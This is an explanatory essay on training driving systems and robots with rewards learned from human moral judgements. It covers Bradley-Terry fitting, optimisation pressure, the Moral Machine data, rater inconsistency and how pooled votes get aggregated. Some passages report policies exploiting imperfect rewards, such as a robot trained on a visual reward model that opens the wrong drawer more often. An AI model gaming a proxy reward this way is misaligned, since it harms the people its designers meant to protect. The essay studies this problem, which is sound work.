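# Rewards learned from human moral judgements in safety-critical autonomous systems: how optimisation enlarges their errors, and how to catch it

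## How human moral judgements become a reward for a machine

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's opinions of its behaviour. People compare things the machine has done, or might do, and say which they prefer. A statistical model learns to predict their answers, and training then adjusts the machine's behaviour until it scores well on that model. The idea has roots in economics, where theorists infer what people want from what they choose. Machine-learning researchers popularised its present form in 2017 (Casper, Davies et al., 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Its appeal is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate or write down as a formula.

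RLHF is best known for training chatbots, but researchers now use it and similar methods to train driving systems and robots on human judgements, some of which concern what is safe or right. A model of those judgements will be wrong in places. Training can turn a small error in the model into something the machine does regularly, and in a car or a medical system this can kill people.

### From comparisons to scores

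A driverless car might come round a bend and detect two people in its lane, too close for it to stop in time. It could stay in its lane and brake, swerve left towards a cyclist, or swerve right into a concrete wall, which would endanger anyone in the car.

An engineer could write a rule, such as "minimise casualties", for choosing whether to stay, swerve left or swerve right. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that such a rule is easy to write but leaves out the context and implicit duties that people bring to these situations. They trained a small neural network to make the choice, and therefore asked raters (people whose judgements train or test the system) to look at pairs of trajectories and pick the more ethically appropriate one. Only two raters took part, both from a college population and neither with any training in ethics, so "human preference"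 in that system means what two people preferred, as the paper acknowledges.

The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each outcome a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scored option is 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Suppose 73% of raters prefer hitting the wall to staying in lane, and 73% prefer staying in lane to hitting the cyclist. Scores of 1 for the wall, 0 for staying in lane and −1 for the cyclist fit both results. These scores also imply that 88% of raters would prefer hitting the wall to hitting the cyclist, although nobody has yet asked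 them to compare those two. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and the fitting procedure produces a compromise.

Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding ten to every score changes nothing. A gap measures how reliably raters choose one outcome over the other, not how much worse the other outcome is. Nearly everyone prefers a scratched bumper to a scratched bumper and a broken headlight, so that pair gets a large gap. When raters split evenly on a choice between lives, the two outcomes get the same score. A machine trained on these scores will therefore put more effort into protecting the headlight than into the choice between lives.

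Nobody can rate every scene a car might meet, so engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a situation and an action and returns a score meant to predict human judgement. In the system of Mbrice and colleagues, a situation is a list of 40 numbers (speed, passengers, pedestrians in each direction and so on). The fitting procedure adjusts the network to maximise the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. The score for any scene the raters never saw is an extrapolation. Casper and colleagues set out the standard mathematics, which also assumes that a person's wishes are consistent with some reward function, and they add that it departs from reality in several ways.

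### From scores to behaviour

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, usually with some randomness. Before training on the reward model there is already a base policy, which for a car commonly comes from imitating human drivers. Training looks for a new policy that maximises

expected reward − KL(new policy, base policy) / β

The expected reward is the average score of the actions that the new policy chooses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, averaged using the new probabilities, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the base policy.

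Here is one possible change to the car's policy.

| Action | Learned score | Base policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Swerve left (cyclist) | −1 | 10% | 10% |
| Swerve right (wall) | 1 | 10% | 40% |

The expected reward rises from 0 to 0.3, and the KL divergence is 0.32. With β at 1, the penalty slightly outweighs the gain, so the base policy has the higher total. With β at 2, the penalty halves to 0.16, and the new policy has the higher total, at 0.14. The scores are the same in both cases, so whoever sets β decides how far the car will go in acting on them.

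The penalty preserves the base policy's driving skill and discourages the new policy from behaviour that was never rated in the reward model's training data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers refine driving policies after the imitation stage, gives the same objective with λ in place of 1/β as the weight on the penalty. (Papers on preference training often use β for that weight, which reverses its meaning.) Not every system has the penalty. Mbrice and colleagues use an algorithm that limits the size of each update but not how far the policy can move over many updates.

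### Two meanings of "against"

When engineers say that a policy "optimises against" a signal, they mean that the signal is its target. Mbrice and colleagues, for example, call their raters' choices "the signal that the RLHF pipeline optimizes against". In ordinary English, acting against people's judgement means doing what they would condemn. A machine can do both at once, and the problem is to explain how training it towards people's judgements can lead it to violate them.

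Suppose the raters in the car example worked from an overhead diagram that left out the passenger. If they had known about the passenger, they would have rated the wall as low as the cyclist, at −1. The wall's learned score of 1 is the proxy, which training maximises, and the score that informed raters would have given is the true objective. A mismatch between the two, whatever its cause, is called mis-specification. At β = 2 the new policy in the table still beats the base policy, because training uses the learned scores. The car has improved from 0 to 0.3 by those scores, but has dropped from −0.2 to −0.5 by the informed ones. It now drives its passenger into the wall four times as often as before, although every step of the procedure worked as designed. This growth of an unwanted behaviour, caused by optimising the policy on the reward, is called amplification.

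In the 2025 talk *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Vanhoucke, an engineer at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, warned that optimising an incomplete or mis-specified objective leads to "undesirable behaviors at best and safety hazards at worst". The objective was imitation of expert drivers, and Vanhoucke proposed training on human preferences as the remedy. That seems right but incomplete, because a preference score is also an objective and can be mis-specified too.

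### What changes when a mistake can kill

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or do other irreversible harm. Researchers developed RLHF mostly on systems that are not safety-critical, such as chatbots, where a user can often discard a bad answer and ask again.

In driving, the situations that matter most are very rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of difficult driving scenes, reports a search through 6.4 million miles of driving logs. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles as unusual, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. Collisions that no manoeuvre can avoid must be rarer still. If a company collected 10,000 ratings spread evenly over its miles, about three would come from scenes like those in the dataset. A reward model could get all three wrong and still agree with the raters 99.97% of the time.

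Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. On the road an error can kill a pedestrian, so developers run the trials in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that collects rewards and penalties in a simulated world before any change reaches the road. This avoids deaths from trial and error, but makes training depend on the simulator as well as on the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that the limits on delay inside a vehicle are strict, so a car on the road has little time to reconsider a decision.

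The
training data also differs from what the car meets on the road. A policy that imitates good drivers learns from the situations that good drivers get into. Once the car drifts slightly off the centre of the lane, its view is less common in the data, so the policy handles it slightly worse and the car drifts further. Yang and colleagues describe how such errors add up until the car leaves the drivable area, and note that training data contains few examples of recovery. A reward model is unreliable in the same situations if its raters mostly saw competent driving.

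### Where vehicles and robots learn from human judgements now

There is no public evidence that any maker trains its vehicles on crash dilemmas, whether its own or those of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose who should die in imaginary crashes. Mercedes-Benz told Fortune (2016) that its official position barred both programmers and automated systems from weighing the value of human lives. In the Wall Street Journal article *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, Berk (2024) put that question to the industry. Waymo's representative talked about reducing the potential for injury, and Volvo's about calm driving within speed limits. The chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, described five rules, such as not cutting in recklessly. None of them described training on dilemmas.

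Some people in the field think the question is confused. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports the view of David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, that the dilemma is a myth because a self-driving car should in theory always be able to prevent the accident. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's argument that the social contract around driving already settles the matter. Twohig's point holds for a well-designed car on a predictable road, but people still step out unexpectedly from behind vans.

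So the three-way choice is a research example, included here because it shows the whole procedure simply. Real systems require moral judgement on more ordinary questions. Mobileye's Shai Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that a single trade-off, how much speed to give up for safety, bears on 99% of the moral questions that autonomous vehicles raise.

Waymo's raters have to weigh safety against progress. For each difficult scene in the dataset that Xu and colleagues describe, a model proposes up to 64 trajectories, a filter cuts them to about a dozen, and trained raters pick three and score them from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a violation of safety or of the law, or for reacting late, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient progress. Someone chose these deductions, and they set how much danger counts relative to delay. A trajectory whose only fault is a safety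 violation scores 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and makes inefficient progress, and well above 6, the paper's minimum for safe and feasible driving. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide, as they often would in a collision.

A formula then extends these ratings to trajectories that nobody rated. A predicted path within a set distance of a rated one gets that path's full score. Beyond that distance the score falls steeply, but it never drops below 4. A car that turns right when all the rated paths turned left gets 4, and so does one that exactly follows a path the raters scored 0. This minimum is tolerable in a benchmark meant to rank reasonable systems, but in a reward it removes the difference between poor driving and lethal driving. At least one team has used the score as a reward. Their policy, Poutine, was trained on it by reinforcement learning and reached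 7.99, the highest score among the methods discussed in detail by Xu and colleagues, who attribute this result to the match between the reward and the benchmark. A policy trained on a score should do well on that score, so the result is weak evidence about safety.

Much of the other work on driving preferences skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly on pairs of better and worse trajectories, so the result depends heavily on where the pairs come from. Some pairs come from people. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions an earlier lane-changing system that did fit a reward model to preference pairs, which is about as close as road driving comes to the textbook procedure. *TakeAD* (2025) builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the machine. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference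 Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, infer preferences from recordings of human driving, without new ratings, and use them to make simulated traffic more realistic. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, compares the trajectories. Combined with imitation of the raters' top choice, its pairs produced a policy with a better rater score than the human pairs did, perhaps because it supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene against the humans' 3. The human judgement is then two steps away from the policy, and the improvement is measured with the formula that has a floor at 4.

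Less is public about the systems in commercial service. Waymo trains its driving system by reinforcement learning with a learned "Critic" that evaluates the driving, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic's criteria range from safety and traffic law to how comfortable the braking feels. Waymo doesn't explain in either post what human ratings, if any, went into the Critic, or how it weighs comfort against safety when the car stops.

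For robots, the corresponding tool is the visual reward model, which scores an attempted task from camera images. One such model, Robometer, takes eight frames and an instruction and returns a probability of success. It replaces a simple human judgement of whether the robot did what it was told. Even so, when Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a robot policy on Robometer's scores, the robot got better at opening the requested drawer but also opened the wrong drawer more often.

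## What people's moral judgements do and do not specify

The car that learned to hit the wall was following scores that its raters would have rejected if they had known about the passenger. Yet the scores did match the raters' judgements of the incomplete diagram they saw, and the same raters would probably score it the same way a week later. Whether a reward is mis-specified depends on what it should match, and for moral judgements there are at least three candidates.

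### Wrong by what standard?

A signal is repeatable if the raters would give the same answers to the same questions on another day. It is endorsed if they would stand by those answers after learning the relevant facts, thinking it over and seeing how a machine would act on them. It is compliant if it agrees with a particular moral theory or body of law, whatever the raters think. Theories and laws conflict, so anyone who claims compliance has to say which theory or body of law they mean.

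Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two pedestrians, an executive or a homeless person. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to spare characters of higher social status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simpler versions of such choices to 1,129 people in the US and Britain and got closely matching results, so the preference is repeatable, at least across groups of people. But when Moral Machine users could state outright how much status should matter, they wanted the car to treat both people equally (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, 2020). Germany's official ethics rules for automated driving also prohibit distinctions based on personal features. A reward model that favoured the executive would therefore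 predict people's choices well but contradict both their considered view and the German rules.

If the pedestrians are a child and an elderly person, people spare the child, and many say they mean it. The German rules also prohibit acting on that preference. Raters who answered at random would give the two pedestrians equal scores, so their signal would comply with the rules by accident.

Endorsement is the hardest of these properties to measure because nobody can observe what a rater would think after ideal reflection. Researchers approximate it by asking the question in a different way and checking whether the rater gives the same answer.

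### The argument from many judgements

The case for training on people's judgements starts from the idea that each judgement is evidence of what is right. People make mistakes, but different people make different ones, so they cancel out in a large sample, and the average judgement is a good target for a machine.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when individual raters' errors cancel out in a majority vote. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, a majority of 101 raters picks it about 98% of the time. But on a kind of case where each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

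In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. A designer could bridge the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but they reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. One of their examples is the Moral Machine. If a culture placed less value on the members of a minority, a car trained on its choices would reproduce that bias. The Moral Machine's designers avoided this by leaving race out of the scenarios, but Kim and colleagues point out that this was itself an ethical choice, which could not have been derived from the data.

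This defeats the claim that the average preference is the right answer. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people's judgements are fallible evidence of the right answer. But anyone who uses them as evidence also has reason to check whether the people judging have all made the same mistake.

### Mistakes that people share

Many people judge harm done by acting more harshly than the same harm done by failing to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Omission bias* (2020), a preregistered experiment with 313 participants, replicated a 1991 demonstration of it. A meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. There was some sign of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. If individual ratings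 vary by one standard deviation, going from 100 raters to 10,000 cuts the random error in their average from 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves a shared shift of 0.45 unchanged.

The bias is hard to spot in ordinary driving data. In the three-way choice, most raters preferred staying in lane to hitting the cyclist. They may have wanted to protect the cyclist, or they may have disliked a car steering at anyone. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in standard trolley problems, where the option that saves most lives is also the one that requires action. Either reason gives the same learned score until the scene changes. If the cyclist were straight ahead and the two pedestrians off to one side, concern for the cyclist would favour swerving, while dislike of steering at people would favour staying in lane.

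Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separate a preference about the outcome from a preference for doing nothing by presenting every scenario in two versions. In one version of a typical scenario, your friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you say so, and the question is whether you will. In the other, your friend will put the deer down unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will intervene. Someone who wants the deer put down answers yes and then no, while someone who wants it left alive answers no and then yes. A person who answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other, so the answers reflect a preference for doing nothing, not a view about the deer.

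The test does not require anyone to settle whether killing the deer is right, but it is not quite neutral between moral theories. A person might hold on principle that we are responsible for what we do and not for what we allow, say no twice, and stand by both answers. These judgements would be endorsed and consistent with some versions of duty-based ethics, but they would be errors under a theory based only on outcomes.

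Replacing human raters with a language model, as some driving researchers have done, may not help. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025) reports that language models had a stronger omission bias than human participants, probably because of the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots. Among the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, the share of scenarios with a double no ranged from 6% to 55%. The larger model in each family did better than the smaller one, and none of the eight is among the strongest now available. The researchers had picked the 218 scenarios for their difficulty. The average rate of double noes was 30% on these and about 12% on a sample of those they left out.

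How much omission bias matters for cars is unclear. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course over swerving was weak, and effects in the meta-analysis were smaller for decisions than for judgements of wrongness and blame. A developer may therefore collect less omission bias by asking what the car should do than by asking how wrong its behaviour was.

### Preferences that the question creates

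The Moral Machine website went online in June 2016. In each session, visitors saw 13 dilemmas in which a car had to kill one of two groups of up to five characters, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, status and number, and whether they were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and other researchers have used its data to build a voting system for such choices.

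Awad and colleagues measured an attribute's influence as the difference between the probability that users spared a character with the attribute and the probability that they spared one with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For youth the difference was 0.49. The other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their participants were self-selected and that the scenarios made an important unrealistic assumption, that everyone's identity and who would die were always certain. A real car has to act on probabilities, and these 39.61 million decisions contain no direct information about how people would judge such choices.

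Bigman and Gray made the more basic objection that the site forced people to choose whom to kill, so nobody could say that a factor should not count. They randomly assigned people in the US and Britain either to a forced choice or to one that added the option of treating the two groups at risk equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of the people who could choose equal treatment did so.

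A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would score women almost 2 points above men, as large a gap as the one between the wall and the cyclist in the earlier example. Yet almost everyone who had the option of treating men and women equally chose it. Participants in the forced choice could have expressed indifference by answering at random, but they did not. Any reward model trained only on answers to "which is better, A or B?" can likewise learn preferences that people would not express if they could choose indifference.

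In their reply, Awad and colleagues argue that the third option was attractive partly because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. The same policy could be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this problem and run a further study, in which the option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status. But Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

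The reply also reported new data. After their 13 decisions, some Moral Machine users had seen a page with a slider for each factor, whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the strong preferences for saving humans, the young, the greater number and people who crossed legally all remained. The weak ones, such as those for women and for the fit, mostly moved to the midpoint. Status was the only factor on which people's choices clearly differed from their stated views. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's forced choices, which could have biased answers towards that position, although the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only sliders that users had moved.

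So the method seems to have produced the preference for executives but not the preference for saving more lives. The evidence on age conflicts. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider users favoured the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may measure different parts of preferences that are "fragmented, inconsistent" and not yet settled. If they are right, there may be no endorsed answer about age that a reward model could fail to learn.

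### The citizen and the customer

People's clear, sincere answers to two questions can also conflict. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed Americans online about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a second survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

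A further 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car was 19 out of 100 if it would sacrifice them and a relative to minimise casualties, and 50 if it would protect its passengers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 when the law required cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could lead to more deaths overall if it put people off a technology that is safer than human drivers. These were hypothetical purchases in 2015, and the researchers warn that attitudes may change.

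These people were not careless or confused when they gave one answer as citizens and another as customers, and both answers could be repeatable. A company that learns a reward from passengers' ride ratings will probably collect the customer's answer, while one that shows crash diagrams to the public will probably collect the citizen's. Pooling the two would bring the scores for the outcomes closer together, and the car's choice would then depend on how many people the company happened to ask in each role.

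One response is to ask people for principles instead of verdicts on cases. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the crash has a 10 in 11 chance of being a pedestrian, so self-interest now supports the citizen's answer. This deals with partiality towards oneself, but it would not obviously remove omission bias, which people can have without any personal stake.

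### The same question on another day

People don't always give the same judgement when they see the same case twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as dependent children, years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and showed six cases twice, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

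The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. When a case was repeated, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some of this inconsistency. If a rater departs from their usual answer 6% of the time, the fitted gap between the patients' scores is about 2.8, and at 20% it is 1.4. But inconsistency from another source, such as tiredness, also shrinks the fitted gap, so the model wrongly scores the patients as closer together.

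An earlier and smaller experiment suggests that carelessness is not the main reason people's answers change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports on people questioned in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 people in the main analysis were about 99% consistent on cases where nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% consistent on controversial ones. They took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, whereas haste would have made those answers quicker.

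Boerstler and colleagues also trained separate models on different sessions and compared the models' predictions over every pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the mismatch comes from the method, since predictions from models of an artificial rater that followed a fixed rule matched on only 89%.

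A model learns the point at which a rater's preference switches from one patient to the other from close cases, but raters' answers are least stable in those cases. Some raters may be indifferent to which patient the model picks, even though the choice matters greatly to the patients.

People whose judgements are unstable are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how stable their answers and apparent decision rules were, then trained a neural version of the Bradley-Terry model for each person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also grew with time since training in three of four tests.

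A developer who finds such instability cannot simply average the answers, because the average can hide a change of mind. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between the same two patients ten times. Ana chooses patient A five times, thinks about it, and then chooses patient B five times. Ben chooses each patient five times, in no particular order. A standard Bradley-Terry fit ignores the order, so it gives the two patients equal scores for both raters. This is about right for Ben, and asking him again would make the estimate more reliable. It is wrong for Ana, who never thought the patients equal. If she changed her mind for good reasons, the developer should drop her early answers.

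If Ana was getting tired, however, her early answers are the ones to keep. Keswani and colleagues found that their steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons along with their choices. That would help if people report their reasons accurately.

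### Is there anything better to learn from?

Defenders of public preferences can accept most of this and still ask what should replace those preferences. The philosopher John Harris has dismissed the Moral Machine data as "useless" for deciding how cars should behave. On that view, programmers should turn to moral theory. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, reply that there is no agreed theory. Moral theories give different answers, for example, when a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A utilitarian must divert it, while some duty-based theorists say that diverting it is wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people an equal chance of surviving.

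Moral theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions come from a small number of philosophers, who can themselves be swayed by how a question is framed. Ignoring the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". On democratic grounds, public support is also at least one reason for a policy that the public will have to live with.

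Savulescu and colleagues propose treating public attitudes as one input to deliberation aimed at coherence between attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles, rather than having a car copy the average preference. Many people would favour their own ethnic group in a crash, for example, and a policymaker should ignore that preference however strong it is. Attitudes should carry most weight where reasonable theories disagree, and much less where there is an ethical consensus.

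Moral judgements can be evidence without their average being a good target, because averaging does not remove shared biases or preferences that people state only because the question forces a choice. This holds even though, as defenders of averaging rightly say, nobody has a complete and agreed set of moral answers to train on. Researchers can also find many of these faults without knowing the right answer. Answering no to both questions about the deer reveals a preference for inaction, whether or not euthanasia is right, and a "treat equally" option shows whether people want a factor to count at all.

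In the crash case, the proposal would discard the preference for executives over homeless people, which people disown and hardly any moral theory supports. Serious theories disagree about whether to sacrifice one person for several, so public attitudes would count for more on that question. The developer would still have to decide whether to use the citizen's answer or the customer's.

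## Combining many people's judgements into one reward

Even if the developer settles on the citizen's answer, and every rater gives a considered judgement that they would repeat and stand by, the raters will still disagree. A reward gives each outcome only one score, so the fitting procedure has to combine their judgements, by a rule that the developer may never have chosen. Mis-aggregation is mis-specification that arises at this step. The data records each person's judgement correctly, but the way the reward combines them makes it depart from the true objective.

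### How the fit counts votes

The driverless car is on its bend again, with two pedestrians in its lane and a cyclist to the left, but now there is also a second cyclist in front of the wall on the right. Staying in lane kills the two pedestrians, swerving left kills one cyclist, and swerving right kills the other cyclist and injures the passenger. Fifty-five per cent of the raters believe that a car should not steer at anyone who was out of its path, so they rank staying first, then left, then right. The other 45 per cent want as little harm as possible, so they rank left first, then right, then staying.

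Staying would beat either swerve by 55% to 45% in a direct vote. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives staying a score of 0, swerving left 0.53 and swerving right −0.99, so a car trained on these scores will favour swerving left.

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Fitted model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left over staying | 45% | 63% |
| Staying over right | 55% | 73% |
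| Left over right | 100% | 82% |

The model must fit three percentages by adjusting only two gaps between scores. All the raters prefer left to right, and fitting that preference raises left's score and lowers right's. Left then scores higher than staying, even though most raters prefer staying to left.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a fit always ranks options by Borda count, an option's average chance of beating each of the others. Left beats staying 45% of the time and right 100%, so its Borda count is 0.725. Staying gets 0.55 and right 0.225.

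The proof is short. The fitting procedure stops when no small change to any score would make the raters' choices more probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for every option a,

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(a preferred to z)

Here z runs over all the options, including a itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, apart from the tie, which does not affect the order. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score r(a) for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

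This holds when there is plenty of data, every pair comes up equally often and each option can take any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's own paper. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that people's choices followed a single set of scores. Applying the equation to raters who disagree is new.

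### Is the Borda winner the wrong winner?

One could defend the swerve to the left because no rater ranked it last, whereas 45% ranked staying last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptance over the support of a narrow majority. The fitted reward is therefore mis-aggregated only if the developer wanted the majority's choice rather than the compromise.

The influence of the third option, swerving right, is harder to defend, because no rater ranks it first. If the developer leaves it out of the comparisons, staying beats swerving left by 55% to 45% and gets the higher score. If the developer includes it, staying still wins as long as swerving right makes up less than 10% of the options offered for comparison, but above 10% swerving left wins. Whether the car spares the pedestrians or the cyclist therefore depends on how often raters happened to see swerving right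 as an option.

Near-duplicates have the same effect. If the software that proposes manoeuvres generates five slightly different swerves to the right, the average for left rises because left beats all five. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues that gives an option less weight the more similar options there are. It works once someone has defined how similar two options are. For trajectories, that definition is a judgement about what matters in driving, since two paths half a metre apart may differ only in comfort, or one may hit someone and the other miss.

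Many developers replace each set of answers with the majority's verdict before fitting, which changes the voting rule. The fit then ranks options by how many others they beat in a head-to-head vote (the Copeland rule), and staying wins. But a 55% majority now looks unanimous in the data. With no disagreement recorded, the gaps between the fitted scores grow without limit unless the developer adds something to restrain them.

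Practical reward models also cannot score each option independently, because they compute scores from features of the scene. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. For some populations and features, every rater prefers one option but the fitted reward scores the other higher. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and matching more influential comparisons can mean getting a unanimous one wrong. A full Borda count always scores the unanimously preferred option higher. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

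### Averaging people instead of answers

Instead of pooling the answers, one can model each person separately and then combine the models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. Their method collects comparisons, learns a model of each voter, summarises all the models in one, and uses the summary to hold a vote among the options when a dilemma arises. A self-driving car would hold the vote only if it had no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

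Each voter's model is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their ages. An outcome's score for that voter is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. For each feature, the summary uses the average of all voters' weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their model the common voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, all accept the option with the highest average score as a winner. They conclude that a designer need not worry about which rule to use. But Borda and Copeland disagree about the car on the bend. The summary removes that disagreement before the vote by replacing the two camps with one average voter and some random noise. If that voter slightly prefers "stay" to "left", and nearly always prefers "left" to "right", then the voter must prefer "stay" to "right" even more often. Only 55% of the real raters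 prefer "stay" to "right". The decision to average therefore matters more than the choice of voting rule, because a later vote cannot undo the averaging.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how averaging people's weights affects a minority. They assume two groups, with everyone in a group giving the same weights to an outcome's features, and represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. Subtracting the second outcome's features from the first's gives another arrow, and a group prefers the first outcome if this arrow is less than 90 degrees from its own. If these difference arrows point in all directions equally often, the share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree is the angle between their weight arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. The share of disputed cases decided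 the minority's way is the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged one, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

When arrows are averaged, a minority that disagrees more with the majority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases. If a 30% minority's arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas. The averaged arrow lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 26% of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, the groups disagree on five dilemmas in six. Most of the minority's arrow now cancels part of the majority's instead of turning it, so the averaged arrow lies only 18.8 degrees from the majority's and the minority wins 12.5% of the disputed cases.

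A majority vote on each case would give this minority nothing, so it does better under averaging. But nobody chose 12.5%, and a designer who thinks of an average as a fair compromise would probably expect something nearer 30%. Members of real groups also differ from one another. If the arrows keep their fitted lengths, people who answer more consistently have longer arrows and more influence, whether or not they care more.

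### Raters who answer strategically

So far everyone has answered honestly, but in the car example the majority could do better by lying. If all of the 55% falsely ranked right above left, left's Borda count would fall to 0.45 and staying would win with 0.55. Slightly more than 35 liars in every 100 raters would be enough to change the result. This works only if the minority answers honestly. If everyone in both groups falsely ranks right above left, right wins with a Borda count of 0.725. The car then swerves right, and every rater is worse off than if all of them had been honest.

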